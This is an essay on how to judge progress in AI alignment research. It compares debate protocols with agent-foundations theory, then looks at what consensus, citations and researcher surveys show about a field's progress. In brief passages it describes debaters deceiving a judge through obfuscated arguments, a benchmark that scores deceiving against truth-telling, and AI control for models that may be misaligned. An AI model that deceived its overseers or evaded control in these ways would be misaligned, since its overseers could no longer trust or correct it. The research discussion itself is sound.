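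In these later experiments the judge could rely on verified quotations from the text, which served the same purpose as the pixels had earlier. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than a single adviser throughout. It also did better than the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but this second comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information.

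The evidence for debate is strongest on questions that a short quotation can settle. Barnes and Christiano found their problem in long chains of reasoning, which the successful experiments hardly tested. One team has since trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol on multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning. The team reported a failure and concluded that gradient-based training did not produce the behaviour that the theorem's guarantees assume. It did not think the size of the models fully explained the failure.

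Comparing protocols is difficult too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) criticizes earlier experiments on debate for not carrying over to other protocols. It proposes a common measure, the difference between an agent's score for telling the truth and its score for deceiving. The paper demonstrates this measure only on debate, but it could also be used to compare debate with a single-prover protocol.

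### Agent foundations: programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the 1980s theorists noticed that if the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy ends it.

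Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues gave a sturdier rule in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

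1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The same reasoning has an unpleasant consequence, which Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed in 2022. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though such a program sounds friendlier than FairBot. The proof uses the same four steps, with S now the statement that both programs defect.

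The 2014 proof elaborates the older idea of cooperating with copies, since FairBot also cooperates with differently written programs. But it assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. In 2019 Critch published another elaboration, which removes this assumption by using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In the same year Caspar Oesterheld proposed a competing approach that needs no proofs. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but with a small probability it cooperates immediately, so that the simulations don't go on forever. If this probability is 5%, two such programs run about 20 levels of simulation on average. In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer elaborated this approach to work with three or more players.

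### Logical induction and embedded agency

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real reasoner does, so a mathematician can reasonably give a conjecture a probability of 80%. In April 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published two papers that split the problem of assigning such probabilities into parts. One method learned statistical patterns among logical claims and the other respected logical relations between them, but nobody had an algorithm that did both.

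*Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues in September 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a share in a conjecture and a share in its negation together cost $0.90. A trader can buy both and make $0.10 whichever is true. The logical induction criterion says that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so gaps like this have to disappear in the long run. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. They also showed that when true statements follow a pattern, the algorithm can learn to give them high prices before anyone has proved each one.

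This is the clearest integration in either line. A single criterion gave both earlier properties and several new ones, including reasonable beliefs about the algorithm's own future beliefs. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of the guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

Other researchers have built on it through proliferation. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy adapted the idea of a market that no gambler can beat to forecasting with incomplete models, which describe only some features of the data. In 2023 *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, applied similar reasoning to decisions.

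*Embedded Agency* organised this work and much else around four problems: how an agent that is part of the world should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. The essay contains no new theorem. Like Parsons's four needs, the problems have to be judged by the theories they lead to.

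### Infra-Bayesianism and a line that stands apart

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses the problem of modelling a larger world. A standard Bayesian learner needs the true description of the world to be among its hypotheses, which is impossible if that description doesn't fit in the learner's memory. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result:

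choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all distributions μ in the set, of the expected reward

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected value of leaving it is between 4 and 8. The agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value, so it takes the umbrella. Economists had used this rule since 1989. Kosoy and Appel added a theory of how such an agent should update its beliefs and learn.

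In 2024 Kosoy gave an algorithm for simple repeated choices of this kind. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which gives bounds on how far a learner can fall short of the result it could have guaranteed. This work is an elaboration because it extends an existing theory from mainstream machine learning and weakens its assumption that one of the learner's models is exactly right. It improved on the best known bounds for two standard problems, but didn't address how much computation the learner needs.

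Natural latents, another active line of research, is more isolated. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two agents that make the same predictions must also have concepts that can be translated into each other, and in 2025 they published conditions that guarantee such translation. Their theorems don't depend on Löb's theorem, logical induction or infra-Bayesianism.

### The verdicts

| Criterion | Debate | Agent foundations |
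|---|---|---|
| Results reused | Strong | Strong within strands, weak between them |
| Assumptions weakened | Strong, but with losses of scope | Strong within strands |
| Rivals compared | Mostly on paper | On paper only |
| Novel predictions | A few, with mixed results | None tested on AI systems |
| Link from model to real systems | Weak | Very weak |

One can judge reuse by imagining an earlier result deleted and checking which later results depended on it. Without cross-examination, the 2026 bound on how much a judge has to read would lose its method of proof. Without the discovery of obfuscated arguments, the prover-estimator theorem would still hold, but nobody would have had a reason to look for it. In agent foundations, logical induction doesn't depend on FairBot, and the 2025 regret bounds would hold without logical induction, though Kosoy might not have reached them by the same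 route. Debate is therefore one research programme with several branches. Agent foundations looks more like several small programmes that share a framework, which isn't a fault in itself but means that progress in one is little evidence of progress in the others.

Debate researchers also have a good record of weakening assumptions, but someone who values scope could judge that record quite differently. The 2018 theorem covered all of PSPACE, while the later protocols with limited debaters cover only problems whose arguments can be written out in full or are stable. If the aim is to supervise real models, the smaller result is worth more, because no company will ever have an all-powerful debater. By the same reasoning, the February 2026 paper advances complexity theory but is a step back in realism. Agent foundations has fewer such trade-offs. For example, Critch's limited FairBots still cooperate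 if the limit on proofs is high enough.

Both lines can be compared with their rivals on paper. Chen and colleagues state exactly which computations their approach covers, so a reader can see that debate is still needed for fragile ones. Oesterheld's program uses simulations instead of searching for proofs, but in the example above it cooperates with a pure defector 5% of the time, which FairBot never does. To compare debate with its rival in practice, someone would have to give both protocols the same questions and pay a team to try to fool the judge. Both camps should also agree beforehand on what counts as fooling the judge, as Cogitate's organisers would advise.

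The criteria differ most in how they treat predictions. Debate's strongest predictive success so far was the warning that honest play might be too hard to compute. Experiments with people confirmed it, but this success counts against the original protocol. By Popper's standards, a programme is healthy when its researchers look for its failures. By Lakatos's, the repairs of 2023 and 2025 are theoretically progressive, because they imply that trained debaters should do well where the old rules failed. They are not yet empirically progressive, and the one reported test of the prover-estimator protocol on trained models went badly. Debate does better on Laudan's count of solved problems, because every removed assumption is a solved conceptual problem. Logical induction does better still on that count, because it solved several conceptual problems at once, though it has no empirical record.

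*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists what is still needed to link debate to real systems. Debate would need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour. Even with all of these and continued training during use, the argument would cover only settings where single mistakes do little harm. Still, researchers can work on each item. Agent foundations lacks a comparable list. Its theorems apply to a trained network only if the network meets their conditions, and the theorems give no reason to think it does. A defender can answer that the theorems describe good reasoning, and that someone has to know what good reasoning is before checking whether a network does it. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the field having decades to work, which Shimi doubted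 it would get.

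## Agreement, citations and researchers' verdicts on their own fields

Judging a line of research by its theorems can take months, which funders and students rarely have. They tend to rely on quicker signs, such as whether researchers agree with one another, use one another's work, and think their field is making progress. These signs measure different things, and each can improve even while researchers are learning nothing new.

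| Sign | Usual evidence | How it can improve without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The share of experts who accept an answer; the similarity of reviewers' scores | Dissenters leave, or nobody hires them |
| Reuse | Citations; later results that depend on earlier ones | Authors cite out of habit, or build on a mistake |
| Opinion about value | Surveys and essays in which researchers judge a field | Optimists are more likely to join the field and stay |

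### Agreement at the frontier and in the core

The sociologist Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983) brought together seven years of his studies comparing the natural and social sciences. He separated a field's core, the few theories its members accept and teach to undergraduates, from its research frontier, where people make new claims that their colleagues will mostly forget. The cores differed, as most people would expect. Physics and chemistry textbooks cited few works, most of them old, while sociology textbooks cited hundreds, most of them recent. According to *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016), Cole found little difference between the fields at the frontier, where he looked at citations, peer reviews and other evidence.

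Some of his evidence came from an experiment on grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation. Cole and two colleagues took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals in each of three areas, chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, and sent them to new reviewers. The new reviews would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Economists did not disagree noticeably more than physicists. Harnad complained that the published report was incomplete on crucial points and left readers to guess at parts of the method. Reviewers of proposals also judge what a project will be worth, which is harder to agree on than whether a finished result is correct.

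If Cole was right, disagreement among alignment researchers about which new work is promising doesn't distinguish their field from physics. It matters more whether the field has a core, such as a set of results that any textbook would have to include.

Evans and colleagues looked for signs of a core in the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from eight disciplines, published between 1991 and 2011. They judged a discipline to have more consensus if its language was concentrated in fewer terms. They inferred rapid discovery at the frontier if few terms survived from one period to the next, and a stable core if the surviving terms made up much of the text. The natural sciences differed consistently from the social sciences, though some disciplines ranked in unexpected places. Shared vocabulary is only a rough guide to shared beliefs, since physicists who accept string theory, for example,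 use the same words as those who reject it.

Citations can also mislead. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price proposed an index for identifying fast-moving sciences by how recent their references were. Later work traced his results to differences in the literatures' growth rates. If authors picked references at random from everything published so far, a literature that doubles every five years would have about half its references from the last five years, because half of all earlier papers would be that recent. For a literature that doubles every fifteen years, the share would be 1 − 2^(−5/15), or 21%. The faster-growing field would seem to be making discoveries faster, even though both fields chose their references at random. Alignment research has grown quickly, so it would probably score well on Price's index regardless of what its papers contained.

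### How often researchers confirm their hypotheses

Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, tried a less direct measure. Most scientists want their hypotheses to be true, but they should have to admit failure more often in a field where data and theory leave little room for interpretation than in one where they can choose among many ways of analysing the data.

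Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers presented as tests of a hypothesis and sampled 2,434 of them. Of these, 84% reported at least partial support for the hypothesis. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2%, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5%, so the odds of a positive result were about 2.4 to 1 and 10.8 to 1. After correcting for papers that tested several hypotheses, Fanelli put the odds in psychology and psychiatry at about five times those in space science. With a further correction for whether research was pure or applied, the odds in the social sciences were about 2.3 times those in the physical sciences.

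The ranking had exceptions, since positive results were more common in both physics and chemistry than in the general social sciences category, and were common in applied disciplines whatever their subject. The statistical models explained at most about 5% of the variation between papers. Fanelli also knew each paper's discipline when he scored it, so his expectations could have affected the scores. However, an assistant with only brief instructions agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers.

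A high success rate also has several possible causes. Researchers may be biased, journals may reject negative results, or researchers may have chosen hypotheses that were likely to be true given what they had already seen. Fanelli could not separate these explanations. Fanelli's later count of 4,656 papers, cited in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (2015), makes the measure even harder to interpret, because the share of positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. If this share measured how loosely a field connects theory to data, that connection would have become much looser across science as a whole in 17 years.

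Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines on several measures. They concluded that the evidence fits a gradual scale of disciplines better than a sharp division into hard and soft sciences. None of this measures accumulation directly. The closest evidence Fanelli mentions comes from meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one effect. The results of the combined studies seem to vary about as much in the physical sciences as in the social sciences, which suggests that empirical findings accumulate to a similar degree in both.

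### Whether progress needs consensus

Cole later argued that sociology makes little theoretical progress because it has almost no core. Researchers in a field with a core can tell which problems they are equipped to solve, and they share standards for judging a solution. He thought sociologists often choose problems for personal or political reasons, and so take on ones that nobody can yet solve. When their theories conflict, they have no agreed way of deciding between them.

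Randall Collins reached a similar verdict in 1994 but gave a different cause. In his account, natural scientists inherit equipment that they can modify to produce new phenomena. Astronomers, for example, can build a better telescope and see things nobody has seen before. New discoveries bring more prestige than disputes about old ones, so scientists move on. As Evans and colleagues explain, Kuhn thought that consensus leads to rapid discovery, while Collins thought that each encourages the other. In Collins's view, social scientists had plenty of data but no equipment that reliably produced new phenomena. He thought artificial intelligence was one place where they might find such equipment.

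Language models are equipment of this kind, so on Collins's account people who experiment on them should come to agree fairly easily. People who prove theorems about ideal agents have nothing comparable. But Collins's mechanism also gives a reason to distrust the agreement it produces, since scientists may leave a claim alone because they no longer benefit from arguing about it.

Joseph Berger, David Willer and Morris Zelditch replied to the pessimists in *Theory Programs and Theoretical Problems* (2005). They agreed that sociology has no core that almost everyone accepts, but denied that theory needs one to grow. In their view, a research programme is enough, because its members share methods and standards that let them tell which problems are solvable and settle disputes with evidence. They examine three programmes and argue that these serve some of the functions that paradigms serve in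 Kuhn's account.

The reply refutes the claim that theory cannot grow without universal agreement, since expectation states theory, for instance, grew without Marxists having to accept it. But it doesn't answer a weaker version of Cole's complaint. When two programmes give conflicting accounts of the same thing, the standards shared within each one don't help anyone choose between them. The members of a small group with its own standards can also all be wrong together.

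Some evidence suggests that sociologists now disagree about standards as well as theories. In *Report Reflection, Part 2* (2026), the sociologist Rubin summarises survey and interview studies in which they differ over whether objectivity is possible, or even desirable. Rubin points out that these data are old. Much of the stronger evidence concerns visible things like conference themes, and there is much less evidence about the quality of the research itself. Rubin found that the more important the evidence was, the weaker it tended to be.

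### Philosophy as a test of the criterion

Philosophy is a useful test of agreement as a criterion for progress, because David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed philosophers' views twice, and many of the questions are centuries old. Their 2009 PhilPapers survey put 30 questions to 1,972 philosophers at leading departments, and 931 answered. The 2020 survey was longer and went to a broader group of 7,685, of whom 1,785 answered.

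| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Does an external world exist, and can we know about it? | Yes 82% | Yes 80% |
| Is there a god? | No 73%, yes 15% | No 67%, yes 19% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism, and do we have it? | Yes to both 59% | Yes to both 59% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 57%, no 27% | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 31%, one box 21% | Two boxes 39%, one box 31% |

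The populations and the methods of counting answers differed, so the small changes don't mean much. But after eleven years of work, philosophers clearly still disagreed on these questions.

In a 2015 paper, *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers used the first survey in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers have not converged much on the big questions of their field.
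2. If they have not converged, they have not converged on the truth.
3. So they have made less of this kind of progress than one would like, and less than the hard sciences have made on their own big questions.

The second step is a matter of logic, so the argument is hard to resist once someone accepts the survey as evidence for the first. Chalmers still thought philosophers had made some progress on smaller questions and understood the big ones better. He thought their views had not converged because a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much, so the two sides still disagree, though in a more sophisticated way.

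Daniel Stoljar replied in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that this reasoning confuses a topic with the questions people ask about it. When philosophers solve a question, it often moves to another field, or a new question on the same topic replaces it. The new question sounds like the old one, so philosophy seems not to have progressed. Descartes, for instance, argued that no machine could use words flexibly enough to answer whatever people said to it, and took this as a sign that the human mind is not a machine. Few philosophers would argue that way today, but many still doubt that a physical account could explain why pain feels like anything. A survey on whether the mind is physical would show disagreement both in Descartes's time and now.

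Stoljar's reply shows that a field can make a lot of progress while its level of disagreement stays constant. But the reply is easy to abuse, since the members of any stagnant field could describe their old disputes as successors to settled ones. Using it fairly requires stating the earlier question precisely and showing that people on both sides of the present dispute now accept the same answer to it. Such agreement is hard to show even for Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which philosophers often give as an example of a settled result. The paper presented counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, but in the 2020 survey nearly a quarter of those who answered the question still favoured that view.

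Like Arrow's theorem, Newcomb's problem shows that people can learn much more about what follows from each position without agreeing on which to take, and a survey of this kind misses what they learned. In the problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and you may also take a second box containing a small sum. Philosophers disagree about what to do, but in the half-century after Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, they came to largely agree that one theory of rational choice recommends taking both boxes, that another recommends taking only the closed box, and why.

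The opposite problem is agreement that is real but owes little to research. About four in five philosophers believe in the external world, but nearly everyone already did before there were any philosophers, and no argument against the sceptic has won general acceptance. So the level of agreement is less informative about progress than whether it changed, and whether an argument or an observation changed it.

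Philosophers judge their field less harshly than Chalmers does. When the 2020 survey asked how much progress philosophy makes, about 42% answered "a lot" and about 47% "a little". These answers may be biased, because the respondents had chosen to spend their careers on philosophy.

### Whether alignment researchers build on one another

In February 2023 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would finish in roughly a third or a quarter of the time. He thought that few people have a promising vision of the problem, and that each tends to pursue their own. Assistants can help one of them work faster, but adding another person with a vision mostly starts a separate project. He concluded that the field needed many years because adding people could not make up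 for a lack of time.

This claim is about dividing work among people at the same time, and a field can fail at that while still accumulating results. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem almost alone for seven years. Three more mathematicians might not have saved him five of those years, but he could still start from what Ribet had proved.

Others replied that Soares had overlooked interpretability, which tries to find out what a trained model is computing, and scalable oversight, which includes debate. One later line of interpretability work illustrates the reuse they had in mind. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used small models to study how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. In 2023 two groups used sparse autoencoders to separate such concepts in small language models, and in 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a large one. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind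 reported that it did worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks, and gave it lower priority. Each group used what the previous ones had published, and the last result corrected expectations that the earlier ones had raised.

In late 2023 Gavin Leech and a colleague published an index of active research agendas and complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that there was no common knowledge of which projects researchers had abandoned or renamed, and why. When Leech entered the field five years earlier, he was warned that it was pre-paradigmatic. He thought the warning was right because the active agendas had since changed completely.

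Evans and colleagues would count some of that turnover as a good sign, because terms also come and go quickly at the frontier of physics. This doesn't conflict with Leech's complaint, which concerns the field's core. Physicists drop most of last year's ideas but keep the established ones in textbooks, whereas alignment researchers, according to Leech, have no agreed place to keep anything. The index was partly meant to fix this. Its compilers have published later editions, but they warned that the first one probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and that nobody, including them, had read all the material.

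At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it had announced in 2018 had largely failed. It had said it would keep most of the results private by default, so outsiders could not have built on them. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and gave priority to policy and public communication. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work independently.

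An organisation has little to gain from calling its own programme a failure, so MIRI's 2020 statement is fairly strong evidence about its programme, though most of that programme was not agent foundations. The 2024 statement is weaker evidence about whether results accumulated, because a field can build steadily on its results and still be too slow, and MIRI had for many years expected the problem to be very hard.

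### The disputes of 2026

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, published a retrospective on the field in 2026. He thinks science advances through new concepts that link up and replace an older way of seeing the world, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at this. He considers early work on decision theory and on cooperation between programs very deep, but concedes that nobody has yet built on it in ways that make the depth obvious. So he judges the work's value more by the kind of progress it aims at than by how much people have reused it. Ngo discloses his stake in the field, and says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety.

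An early contributor to agent foundations, whom the 2014 paper on FairBot credits for its main result, doubted that the field has much connection to the alignment of the AI systems people are now building. The contributor considered it an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy, but said people should avoid overselling it. This is an opinion about the field's relevance and doesn't dispute its theorems. It deserves some weight because it goes against the contributor's own interest.

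Another critic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He acknowledged that some fields have never found such a theory. Without knowing how many, we can't tell from Newton and Darwin whether to expect one for intelligence.

The participants also disagreed about which work belongs to the field. One defended recent technical work on safety and named several promising lines, including game theory for many agents and causal accounts of what an agent is. Ngo replied that he would class at least those two as agent foundations, so a count of each approach's successes would depend on who classified the work.

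Later replies to a different essay covered similar ground. Its author compared agent foundations to the parts of continental philosophy that build theories on top of theories, particularly the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who expressed his ideas about language and desire in diagrams and algebraic symbols. The author wrote that these can be fun to work through and that using them signals intelligence, but that they predict little. Critics objected that the essay gave hardly any examples from agent foundations, and noted that it accused researchers of both too little rigour and too much formalism.

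The comparison with Lacan fails for the theorems of agent foundations. Anyone with the training can look for a false step in the proof that two FairBots cooperate, but it is hard to say what a mistake in one of Lacan's formulas would look like. The comparison works better for the claim that a theorem describes real AI systems, because agent foundations has no agreed way to show that such a claim is wrong.

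One sympathetic reader ended a talk in Tokyo by asking why nobody had checked whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian reasoner. A defender of agent foundations objected that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Others answered that present systems still give some information about what kind of superintelligence people are likely to build, and so about which theorems are worth proving.

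*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a similar disagreement about AI control, which aims to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is misaligned. According to the post, which describes their views from memory, Ryan Greenblatt valued control because it offered a practical way forward soon, while John Wentworth doubted that it would lead to better ideas. Both could have been right. A commenter suggested that groups find it easier to agree that someone has solved a problem than to agree on what the problem is fundamentally about. If so, agreement will tend to form around practical work first, even if work on fundamental questions turns out to matter more.

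### Surveys and networks of alignment research

Systematic studies of the field are few, and they measure different things. The most recent, by Roytburg and Miller in December 2025, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. Despite this separation, researchers can use results from people they have never written with. The sample also leaves out the online essays in which much of agent foundations first appeared.

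A survey published earlier in 2025 asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Such ratings are forecasts, so specialists could all agree on them before anyone had found anything. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, and few thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human-level general abilities. Like MIRI's statement of the same year, this is an opinion about progress relative to a deadline.

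The study that comes closest to mapping the field's literature is from 2022. Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected papers and forum posts, then grouped the research articles by the similarity of their text. They found that the field was growing rapidly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. But similar wording can't show whether one article relies on another.

None of these studies measured whether later work depended on earlier results. Citation counts would help only a little, since authors also cite work they don't use. A better study would draw a random sample of papers and have two people independently record which references each paper's main result depends on.

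### Where agreement comes from

Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, argued that consensus in a field depends partly on its subject and partly on researchers' social practices. Researchers in fields with more consensus can more easily get money, organise large projects and teach long sequences of courses, and these advantages can then strengthen the consensus. Organisational researchers had less consensus partly because they valued variety in theories and methods. Pfeffer warned that this lack of consensus made it harder for them to advance and to compete with economists for funds.

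Pfeffer also noted that surveys may measure perceived rather than actual agreement. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked some philosophers to guess their colleagues' answers, and many guessed quite inaccurately. Rubin suggests that sociologists may adjust to what they think others believe, in which case an opinion could dominate a field even though few of its members hold it.

Funding can produce agreement even if everyone is sincere. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 50 believe in an approach and 50 are sceptics. In each round, a funder renews 90% of the believers' grants and 60% of the sceptics', and people who lose their grants leave the field. After five rounds, about 30 believers and 4 sceptics remain, so agreement has risen from 50% to 88% without anyone changing their mind or learning anything.

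Ngo's retrospective describes something like this in alignment. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, one of its staff, said one reason for the modest support for MIRI was that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo believes these choices shaped what people now consider alignment research. The AI researchers' lack of interest may have been good judgement, but once a funder uses agreement to decide what to fund, later agreement is weaker evidence that the decision was right.

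Agreement is better evidence when people change their minds after a result they would have preferred not to find. Barnes and Christiano, for example, had worked on debate for years when they reported the problem of obfuscated arguments, which later debate researchers accepted. It also helps if rivals reach the same view, as Chen and colleagues and debate researchers did about the need for robust arguments.

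One participant in an online discussion of how alignment researchers evaluate each other proposed a test of the field's judgement. Researchers would say which results from several years ago they now regard as progress, and their answers would be compared with how highly they rated those results at the time, using citations or forum votes where no better record exists. If the early ratings were a poor guide, today's deserve little trust. The test would need a long interval and raters who had not spent that time defending their first opinion. Chemists would have rated Prout's hypothesis low in 1870 and much higher in 1920, whereas logical induction, one of the older results in agent foundations, is only ten years old.
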